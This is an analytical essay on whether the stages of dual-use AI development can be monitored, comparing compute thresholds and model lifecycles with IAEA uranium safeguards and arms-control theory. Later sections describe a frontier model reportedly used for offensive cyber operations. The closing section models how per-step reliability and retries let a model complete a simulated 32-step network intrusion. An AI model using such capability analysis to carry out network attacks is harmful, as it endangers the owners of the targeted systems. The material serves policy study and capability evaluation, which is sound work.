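# Monitoring stage transitions in dual-use AI development

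## What are dual-use AI capabilities, and what would count as a stage of development?

A general-purpose AI model is software that developers train on a broad body of data so that it can do many different tasks, such as drafting a letter, translating it or finding the mistake in a computer program. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. A technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military applications. General-purpose models have many of both, because businesses want much of what armies want from them, including planning, coding and sifting large amounts of text. Governments that fear one another's military AI would like to know when a rival's civilian programme turns into a military one. It is an open question whether AI development has a definite moment when this happens, and whether an outsider could see it. Part of the difficulty is that "stage" can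 mean at least three different things.

Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic, illustrates the problem. Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model and attributes its strength in cybersecurity to its wider skill with code, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the flaws in it. In April 2026 the company began offering the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing to help them repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. Within about a month, Anthropic and some fifty partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The bank JPMorgan Chase, an early tester, described the work as defensive, as SFist's *Anthropic's New Model Mythos Is So Dangerous It Isn't Being Released* (2026) reported.

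In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, was using the same model for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, which relayed the story. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny this, and Anthropic did not comment. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* pointed out that it was also unclear whether the model had been used in any live campaign. If the report is right, the bank's engineer and the agency's operator both start by asking the model to find a flaw, and their work differs only afterwards, when the engineer writes a repair and the operator writes an attack.

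Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, borrows two terms from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. *Distinguishability* is how easily other states can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely and deeply both sectors have adopted the technology. When distinguishability is low, an observer needs a lot of information to be sure how a technology is being used. When integration is high, an inspector who gathers that information will probably see military secrets too. General-purpose models have low distinguishability and high integration. GPS began in the defence sector and spread to commercial goods, but most of the interesting advances in AI now come from companies, as The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) observed. Watching military laboratories is therefore no longer a good way to anticipate advances.

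### How developers make and use a model

Developers start by buying or renting specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A leading model needs tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Developers also collect and clean text, code and images from across the internet. At this point, a model that will be used to repair bank software looks the same as one that will be used to attack it, because both need the same processors and largely the same data.

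*Pretraining* comes next. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve the prediction slightly. This process takes weeks or months, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is largely unrefined.

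Few developers publish what they do in detail. One exception is the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six of the institute's models from raw data to finished product. Pretraining the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens took most of the computing power. A shorter "mid-training" phase followed, using about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of software agents at work.

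In *post-training*, developers train the base model further for particular kinds of task. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on worked examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, an automatic checker or a human scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists in fields such as web search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one model in minutes, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. All of this took 13.3 days. The fine-tuning used roughly 330 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the pretraining total. These fields were civilian, but the procedure would be the same for other fields. A developer who wanted a model that was better at finding software flaws could reward it each time it made a test program crash, whatever the customer planned to use it for.

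*Testing* happens alongside all the other steps. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, and they often go back to an earlier step after seeing the results.

*Internal use* is the stage before release, when the developer's own staff use the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that someone must first build even a capable model into a larger system and give it permission to act, for instance to run code or open files. Outsiders see very little of this stage, and Bengio and colleagues count it among the main gaps in public knowledge. A government on close terms with a developer could start using a model at this point, before the public knows it exists.

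A developer can *release* a model by keeping the weights on its own machines and selling access, which lets it watch users and cut them off, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them. Anthropic chose a narrow version of the first option for Mythos. Customers can then *fine-tune* a model on their own data, if the terms allow it, and *integrate* it into other systems by connecting it to databases, software tools or, in a military setting, command networks and weapons. Hickey stresses that fine-tuning costs much less than pretraining, so converting a civilian model is inexpensive.

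Bengio and colleagues note that these steps overlap, and Hickey says the parts of his own four-part scheme are "not clear and discrete stages". The European Commission faced the same difficulty when it had to define, for legal purposes, when a model's lifecycle begins. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the beginning at the start of the large pretraining run. Everything the same developer does to the model afterwards belongs to the same lifecycle and creates no new model. The Commission deliberately drew no lines between these later steps, when a civilian model is most likely to be repurposed.

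### Training compute and inference compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. A rule of thumb gives it from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the arithmetic for a single token. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

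6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Under the European Union's AI Act, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most capable, which gives its developer extra duties. The model in the example is at 60 per cent of that threshold.

The European Commission also accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of which is reached), the example comes to about 3.4 million chip-hours, or two weeks on ten thousand chips. An outsider has some hope of estimating the number of chips and the hours they ran, whereas the first method needs facts that only the developer has. Where the inputs for both methods are available, an inspector can check one result against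 the other.

The rule holds for "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token, but many recent models are not dense. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion parameters but uses only 23.6 billion of them for any one token. With the smaller number, the rule gives about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, which is roughly the computation the chips performed. With the larger number, it gives 3.4 × 10^25, well over the European threshold. An inspector who knew the model's file size but not its design would overestimate the compute by a factor of sixteen.

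*Inference compute* is the computing power used to run a finished model. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the model in the example would have to process about 30 trillion tokens before it had used as much compute as its training did. Inference therefore used to seem unimportant, but it matters more now because developers have found that a model does better on hard problems when it generates long intermediate reasoning before it answers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) still consider training compute the best available proxy for ability before release, but they warn that the link between pretraining compute and ability has weakened for this and related reasons. Someone looking for flaws in a bank's or an enemy's software may get further by running an existing model for longer, and there would be no new training run for anyone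 to notice.

### Three meanings of "stage"

A "stage" of development can mean three things. A *production stage* is a step in making and using a model, such as pretraining or release. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability that is meant to trigger a response, and several developers set such levels for themselves. A *use transition* is the point at which somebody turns a model or its computing power to military purposes. "Stage transition" can refer to a change in any of these senses, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

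| Sense | What changes | In the case of the flaw-finder | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production stage | What the developer is doing | Pretraining ends and reinforcement learning on code begins | Chip purchases, power use, heat, training logs |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | The model can break into a network unaided | Results of tests on the model itself |
| Use transition | Who uses it, and for what | An intelligence agency points it at a foreign network | Contracts, seconded staff, access records, leaks |

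Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold depends heavily on the threshold's wording. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's chief had told him that Mythos, in a test, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official more carefully told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*, 2026). Mythos had crossed a threshold worded as "finds serious flaws in well-defended systems", but the two accounts conflict on whether it had crossed one worded as "breaks into them within hours", and an outsider without access to the test cannot settle which is right.

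In the same episode, the use transition is hard to identify. Testing classified government networks is work for the security services, but it is also defensive, so it falls between the bank example and the attack. Hickey argues that an observer must decide whether a use is civilian or military, which depends on who the user is, before asking whether it is offensive or defensive. By that criterion the network test probably counts as military, though few people would want it to trigger an alarm. Use transitions can also reverse. By late June, according to a New York Times story cited by Khaleej Times, the NSA had lost access to Mythos during a dispute between Anthropic and the government, although the model's capabilities had presumably not declined.

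According to the public record, Mythos went through the three transitions in a fairly natural order. Anthropic trained it, noticed what it could do, and gave it to banks and other partners, and reports of offensive use appeared only after that. Other projects may follow a different order. An army that builds its own model from scratch has made the use transition before the model exists. If a model's weights are published, a group unknown to the developer might fine-tune it past a threshold months after release. A model can also cross a threshold without any production step if a user gives it better tools or more inference compute.

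### Monitoring, latency, and who watches whom

*Monitoring* is collecting information about what a state or company is doing, and *verification* is using that information to judge whether it is keeping an agreed rule. Photographing a data centre by satellite is monitoring. Concluding that nobody in the building trained a model above an agreed size is verification, which requires a rule, a standard of proof and usually much more evidence than the photograph. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as those that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by catching violations. This is a modest standard, and probably the right one for AI.

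Two further terms come from nuclear policy. *Latency* is the capacity within a civilian programme to build a weapon. For example, a country that enriches uranium for power stations has much of what it would need for a bomb. *Breakout time* is the time needed to move from permitted activity to a usable weapon or forbidden capability. Hickey describes something close to latency when he writes that chips, data and algorithms give a state the latent capacity to produce models. The flaw-finder's latency goes further, because the copy that repairs the bank's systems already has most of the skill needed for an attack.

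Breakout time then depends on what a state already has. A state with only the chips would need weeks or months for pretraining. A state with a base model might need about two weeks, judging by K2-Horizon's post-training, and one with a finished model may need little more than new instructions and permissions. These figures are guesses based on civilian practice. Conversion to military use also involves military testing and making the model work with existing equipment. Hickey points out that the longer conversion takes, the easier it is for others to distinguish civilian from military use.

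A state may monitor its own companies or a rival state, and an international body may monitor its members. A state monitoring its own companies has legal authority over them. Under EU rules, a developer must estimate its training compute to within 30 per cent before starting a large training run, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. The US government went further in June 2026 and, according to Khaleej Times, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its latest models to all foreign destinations and nationals.

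A state monitoring a rival has no such powers, and the rival may use its intelligence service to deceive it. Scher and Thiergart build their study around this case, asking how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. States have a reason to try, because they may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). An international body would fall somewhere in between. Its inspectors could count chips in data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for nuclear material, but only where its members let them in.

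The three watchers would see different transitions. A government that supervises its own companies is well placed to learn about training runs and test results. It is also the most likely military customer, so it will often be the first to know about the use transition and have the least reason to disclose it. In the Mythos case, the public evidence of offensive use came from a newspaper's sources.

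## How have inspectors told civilian from military programmes in other technologies?

Uranium enrichment probably has the clearest stages of any dual-use technology. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Today's power reactors run best at around 5 per cent, and some advanced designs at close to 20 per cent, according to the Belfer Center's *The Iran War*. A nuclear explosive is also possible in theory at about 20 per cent, but it would need too much uranium to be practical, and bomb-makers want about 90 per cent. An inspector who can take a sample can measure its enrichment in a laboratory, whatever the plant's owner says the uranium is for.

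### Most of the work looks civilian

The scale is misleading in one respect. Twenty per cent looks a long way from 90, but most of the effort comes at the bottom. Engineers measure that effort in separative work units (SWU). A plant takes in *F* kilograms of feed and turns out *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of waste, known as tails. If x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each, conservation of mass fixes how much feed the product needs:

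F / P = (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T), and T = F − P.

Energy Education's *Separative work unit* gives the work as

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x).

The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope.

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and leaves 0.3 per cent in its tails. It needs 0.897 / 0.00411 = 218.2 kg of feed and discards 217.2 kg. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so

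SWU = 1.76 + 1,253.80 − 1,062.63 ≈ 193.

The same sum for the levels in between shows where the work goes.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium still in the process (kg) | Work done so far (SWU) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 4% | 24.2 | 128 | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 174 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 188 | 98% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 193 | 100% |

About two-thirds of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 4 per cent, an ordinary level for reactor fuel, and about nine-tenths by 20 per cent. The early steps take so much work because the plant has to process and remove a great mass of uranium-238. By 4 per cent, the plant has discarded 194 of the 217 kilograms. The shares shift somewhat if the plant leaves more uranium-235 in its tails, which saves work but uses more feed.

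So even with uranium, a state can do most of the work towards a bomb while producing only fuel. An inspector who waits for 90 per cent enrichment will see only the end of the process. Similarly, pretraining took most of the computing power used for K2-Horizon.

### How inspectors turn the scale into an alarm

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets states without nuclear weapons enrich uranium, provided that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check that they are not making bombs with it. The agency calls these checks *safeguards*, and it bases its rule for when to worry on quantity and time.

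The IAEA's unit of quantity is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* puts this at 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, 75 kg in less enriched uranium, and 8 kg of plutonium. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. Highly enriched uranium metal would take 7 to 10 days, its oxide one to three weeks, and uranium below 20 per cent three to twelve months. The agency assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else, and it excludes the time needed for final assembly.

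The inspection schedule roughly follows these times. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA aimed to detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity within a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months for material in spent fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. A state with a stock of highly enriched metal could in principle finish the weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, before the inspectors were due to notice. When the agency planned how many items to check, it aimed for either a 90 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of detecting a loss, and it usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less.

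These thresholds are based partly on physics and partly on administrative choices. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that many people wrongly take the significant quantity for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it can hardly afford, so any change would cause a political dispute among its members. The compute and capability thresholds now used for AI are open to the same pressure and have much less basis in physics.

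The agency does not need to judge a state's intentions. Its glossary defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities to make explosives "or for purposes unknown", so uranium that a state cannot account for is enough to cause concern. Analysts also identify each state's *acquisition paths*, the sequences of steps that could give it one significant quantity. One path is to remove spent fuel from a declared store, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The analysts assess only whether a path is technically plausible, and the agency plans its inspections accordingly.

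The International Atomic Energy Agency's rule separates nuclear explosives from all other uses of nuclear material, which is not exactly the line between civilian and military use. A state under comprehensive safeguards may put nuclear material in a submarine's reactor, and by arrangement the agency does not apply safeguards to that material while it is there. Identifying explosive use is a narrower and easier task than identifying all military use.

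Nuclear material accounting only works for material that inspectors know about. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states, the International Atomic Energy Agency set out to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives the agency more information and access in states that accept it. Inspectors of AI development would face the same problem with a hidden data centre.

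Coverage is also thinnest in the states that would matter most to an AI agreement. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States it covered only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements that let those governments withdraw material from safeguards. The United States has accepted more intrusive inspections under its missile treaties with Moscow, but neither it nor China has been subject to the regime that people usually mean when they propose "an IAEA for AI".

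Iran has severely tested this system. By June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. Britain, France and Germany gave the agency's board the same figure of more than ten in the E3's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025). By the arithmetic above, Iran had done about 98 per cent of the work needed to produce weapons-grade material. The EU told the board that there was "no credible civilian justification" for the stock. Yet CNA also reported that the IAEA had said before the June 2025 war that it had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme. Inspectors could not tell from the uranium's enrichment level whether anybody had decided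 to build a bomb.

Inspectors also could no longer tell what stage a programme had reached once they lost access. They had been inspecting Iranian sites almost daily until the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. On 13 November 2026, after more than a year without access to the main enrichment sites, the agency reported that it could not rule out diversion or verify where the stock was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, the first such referral in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

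### Why states accept inspectors for some technologies and refuse them for others

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why states have agreed to this kind of intrusion for nuclear technology but not for technologies such as satellites. They point to two properties, distinguishability and integration, which Hickey later applied to AI.

Four attributes can be used to judge how distinguishable a technology's military and civilian uses are. The first is whether the military version looks different, as a battleship does from a cargo ship. The second is whether military and civilian producers use the same equipment and follow the same steps to develop it. The third is whether armed forces keep or operate it in recognisable ways, and the fourth is how quickly it can be converted to military use.

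Integration depends on a technology's range of uses and on its marginal cost, because cheap technology spreads. Vaynman and Volpe score it separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy, and they assume that governments worry more about exposing their armed forces. An inspector at a uranium plant learns little about anything except uranium. But if two states banned armed drones and inspected each other's drone factories, the inspectors might learn the weaknesses of other drones built with the same parts, see unrelated equipment kept nearby, and find out how many drones the country could build in a war. They might also pick up trade secrets.

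Each combination of the two properties has its own consequences for arms control.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Niche technology | *Permissive zone*: few obstacles to an agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | *Detection constraint*: states need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them (nuclear and chemical weapons) |
| Widely used technology | *Disclosure constraint*: inspections are risky, but states can rely on their own intelligence or limit access (warships, aircraft) | *Dead zone*: states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them (cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons, recent drones) |

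To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a data set of 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. Five changed category, which makes 29 episodes: two in the permissive zone, six under the detection constraint, sixteen under the disclosure constraint and five in the dead zone. They rate the support for their theory as strong in 23 episodes, moderate in one and neutral in five. That score is high, but they did the coding themselves, and the evidence for the dead zone is thinner than the total suggests. In three of its five episodes (cyber weapons, drones and space), states considered limits and failed to agree. For motor vehicles, the data set records only that there were no agreements, which is weak evidence if nobody wanted one. The fifth episode is biological weapons, which are covered by a treaty.

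### Missiles, satellites, warships and germs

Civilian and military programmes can become easier to tell apart without any help from inspectors. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet side refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space launchers were larger and still stood on open pads surrounded by equipment. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit long-range missiles in the SALT talks. Other scholars credit better spy satellites for this change, but Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 American intelligence estimate in which analysts distinguished the two programmes by the physical differences between the rockets and their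 launch sites.

Civilian and military space technology became harder to tell apart over time. Early satellites did one job each, and American officials were so confident of recognising an orbiting bomb that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without providing for verification. During the 1970s satellites took on more military and commercial tasks, and spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle; the Americans insisted that it was civilian but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that systems built for other missions had an inherent anti-satellite capability, so nobody could verify a comprehensive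 ban. It added that the necessary inspections might reveal too much about American forces and civilian space activity.

These talks are the best evidence in the study because the same two governments signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979, in the middle of the first round. Hostility alone can hardly explain why they agreed on one technology but not the other. The talks also stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ruined relations that December.

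Warships were easier to tell from civilian ships because they had heavy guns, armour and advanced engines, and shipyards built them by different methods. Intelligence services could therefore tell what was under construction, and the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of the great powers' fleets without using inspectors. When states needed inspectors for widely used weapons, they restricted the inspections. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended inspections after a set period.

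Nuclear technology, by contrast, scores badly on all four attributes of distinguishability. The same plant can make fuel or bomb material, and a weapons programme can pass for a peaceful one until late. States therefore needed inspectors, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept them because nuclear plants are few, costly and isolated from everything else. West German officials complained in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they were worried only about nuclear ones. They also saw an advantage in the inspections, which could convince Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

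The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons in war, which is the easiest activity to observe. Vaynman and Volpe place the technology in the dead zone after 1953, when molecular biology began to spread through medicine and industry. States later agreed on a Biological Weapons Convention but included no system for verifying it, and Vaynman and Volpe count this as moderate support for their theory.

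Chemical weapons have the same scores in the data set: military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, military use is narrow, and civilian use is widespread. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection regime, with limits that the chemical industry demanded to protect its trade secrets. These attributes alone therefore cannot explain why the two treaties differ so much. The chemical case also suggests that states can sometimes manage widespread civilian use when military use is narrow, but this offers limited reassurance about AI, which both sectors use widely.

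### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to look the same as civilian ones. Any sign of a system's purpose would be hidden in its source code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. They also expect AI to become part of so many weapons and products that even limited access could reveal secrets about other forces or companies. They conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", and that states may do better to regulate what others do with AI than what they possess.

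The description of AI has held up well since 2023. A bank and, reportedly, an intelligence agency have used the same Mythos model to look for software flaws, and neither would want a foreign inspector to see what it found. It is less clear whether the conclusion follows from that description, for several reasons.

The theory isolates the effect of technology by holding everything else equal, including the balance of power, domestic politics and how much states want an agreement. This is a reasonable way to study one cause, but it gives weak support for the word "insurmountable". In the theory, states reject inspections when the risks outweigh the benefits, so they might tolerate disclosures they would refuse today if a serious accident or attack made them much more afraid of one another's AI. This can't be relied on, since the anti-satellite talks failed even though both governments saw the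 danger of an arms race.

The data set also covers only finished weapons and the platforms that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe score some of the excluded components and tools in their online appendix. They rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, which would put them in the dead zone as well. They exclude such items mainly because arms control is an effort to manage weapons. They add that including these items would overstate the effect of technology, since states had never seriously considered limiting them and had little to gain from doing so. The choice is defensible, but it means that none of the failures in the data set is a failure to control computing hardware.

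One story in the appendix concerns the means of production. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to decide which machines in German factories were for general use and which were specially intended for making weapons. Many machines could do both, and the firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors struggled to sort machines by purpose even though they had wide powers over a defeated country.

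Nuclear safeguards succeeded by concentrating on the material needed to make a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe score nuclear technology by the capacity to produce that material, but they score AI by the finished software. They do not consider inspecting the large clusters of chips that train frontier models. This omission matters because inspectors need to tell civilian from military use mainly when rules permit one and forbid the other. They would not need to do so under a rule that required notice of every training run above a certain size, whoever ran it. Such a rule would burden civilian developers, and inspectors in a data centre might still see things they should not. But Vaynman and Volpe's evidence is much stronger against a ban on military AI than against a notice rule.

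### A checklist from uranium

Several features of uranium made its stages possible to monitor, and each suggests a question about AI.

- Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few plants can make either. AI would need an ingredient that every dangerous route requires and that only a few suppliers can produce. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for training a model, though a finished model can be copied without making any more of them.
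- Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and kilograms that go missing from one place have to be somewhere else. An AI inspector would need a quantity that a developer could not easily understate, and that bore some stable relation to what a model can do.
- The path to a bomb has been familiar for decades. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 already called the plutonium route "a well-marked trail". Inspectors of AI would need to know which steps must come before a dangerous capability, and whether a developer could skip them.
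- Power stations have little use for uranium enriched beyond 20 per cent, so a large stock at 60 per cent is alarming even without proof of intent. The equivalent would be some activity in AI development for which civilian developers have no good reason.
- Inspectors can visit a nuclear plant without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces. For AI, somebody would have to find a place to take measurements, or a way of taking them, that gave away equally little.

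## Do AI capabilities advance in steps or smoothly?

Uranium enrichment rises continuously, and the IAEA chose where along the scale to set its thresholds. In AI development, the *training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, changes just as smoothly. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51. Developers average this over a large body of text.

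*Scaling laws* are formulas that relate the average loss to the resources used in training. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + A × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, L₀ is a floor set by the fact that nobody can predict text perfectly, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by 11 per cent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A developer can therefore train some small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. Better algorithms lower the curve, so the same compute achieves a lower loss over time.

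The loss curve does not predict ability at a particular task. Loss is averaged over a body of text, very little of which is about breaking into networks, so a model could become much better at this while its loss barely changed.

### The argument over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). On some tests, including multi-step reasoning, small models did no better than chance, while models beyond a certain size scored well above it. If abilities really arrive like this, a developer could cross a dangerous threshold with its next model after seeing nothing unusual in the last one.

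Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps might come from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time will pass 3 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent per digit, the pass rate is 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 59 per cent. If the test gave credit for each correct digit, the improvement would look steady. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same contrast in real results, where accuracy jumps under all-or-nothing scoring while the probabilities that the model assigns to the right tokens improve smoothly. But *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that this explanation covers only some of the abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent.

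Researchers have since looked for jumps inside the models, where scoring matters less. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), language models learn individual skills abruptly, when a few *attention heads* (the components that select which earlier tokens to draw on) settle into the right pattern. Patching a small set of these heads brought out a capability before the model would have acquired it naturally, which is fairly good evidence that some steps are real. The study also supports an older hypothesis that models learn many small skills at different moments, and that these add up to the smooth curves described by scaling laws. Larger models learn the skills sooner on average. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes, in very small models. But a skill such as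 tracking the syntax of a sentence is a tiny part of attacking a network, so a sudden gain in that skill need not produce a sudden gain in the ability to carry out an attack.

Reinforcement learning has probably made the timing of progress depend more on what developers choose to train. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported, citing an MIT Technology Review article. Results are uneven even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), an account of the company's own research work, reported that AI agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code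 to run finished models. Breaking into a computer is easy to check, since the attacker either obtains the password or does not, which may be one reason cyber ability has risen so fast.

### An attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

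If a model succeeds at each step of a 32-step attack independently with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt, it finishes the attack with probability p^32. The same assumptions give the average number of steps completed and the length of attack that the model would finish half the time.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps completed | Length finished half the time |
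|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 | 14 steps |
| 0.97 | 38% | 20.1 | 23 steps |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 | 69 steps |

When the reliability of each step rises slightly, from 0.90 to 0.97, the chance of completing all 32 steps rises about elevenfold. Somebody who recorded only passes and failures would see one model that could not carry out the attack and then another that could. Both sides of the emergence debate are therefore partly right. The individual steps improved smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but the sudden change in the whole attack is more than an artefact of scoring, because an attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps may still not have the data.

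The length in the last column is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the failure rate doubles the length of attack that the model can manage. If developers reduced the failure rate at a constant percentage rate, the length would grow exponentially.

The assumption of independent steps leaves out recovery from errors, which can change the result greatly. If a model with p = 0.90 can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, its chance at each step becomes 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and its chance of finishing rises from 3 to 72 per cent without any gain in underlying skill. A user can get these retries by using more inference compute. In AISI's tests, models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

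Retries help much less if the model fails for the same reason every time, or if a mistake locks it out of the network. A single hard step can then limit the overall success rate. If the model always succeeds at 31 steps and succeeds at one other step 30 per cent of the time, it finishes 30 per cent of its attempts, and that rate will rise only when it gets better at the hard step.

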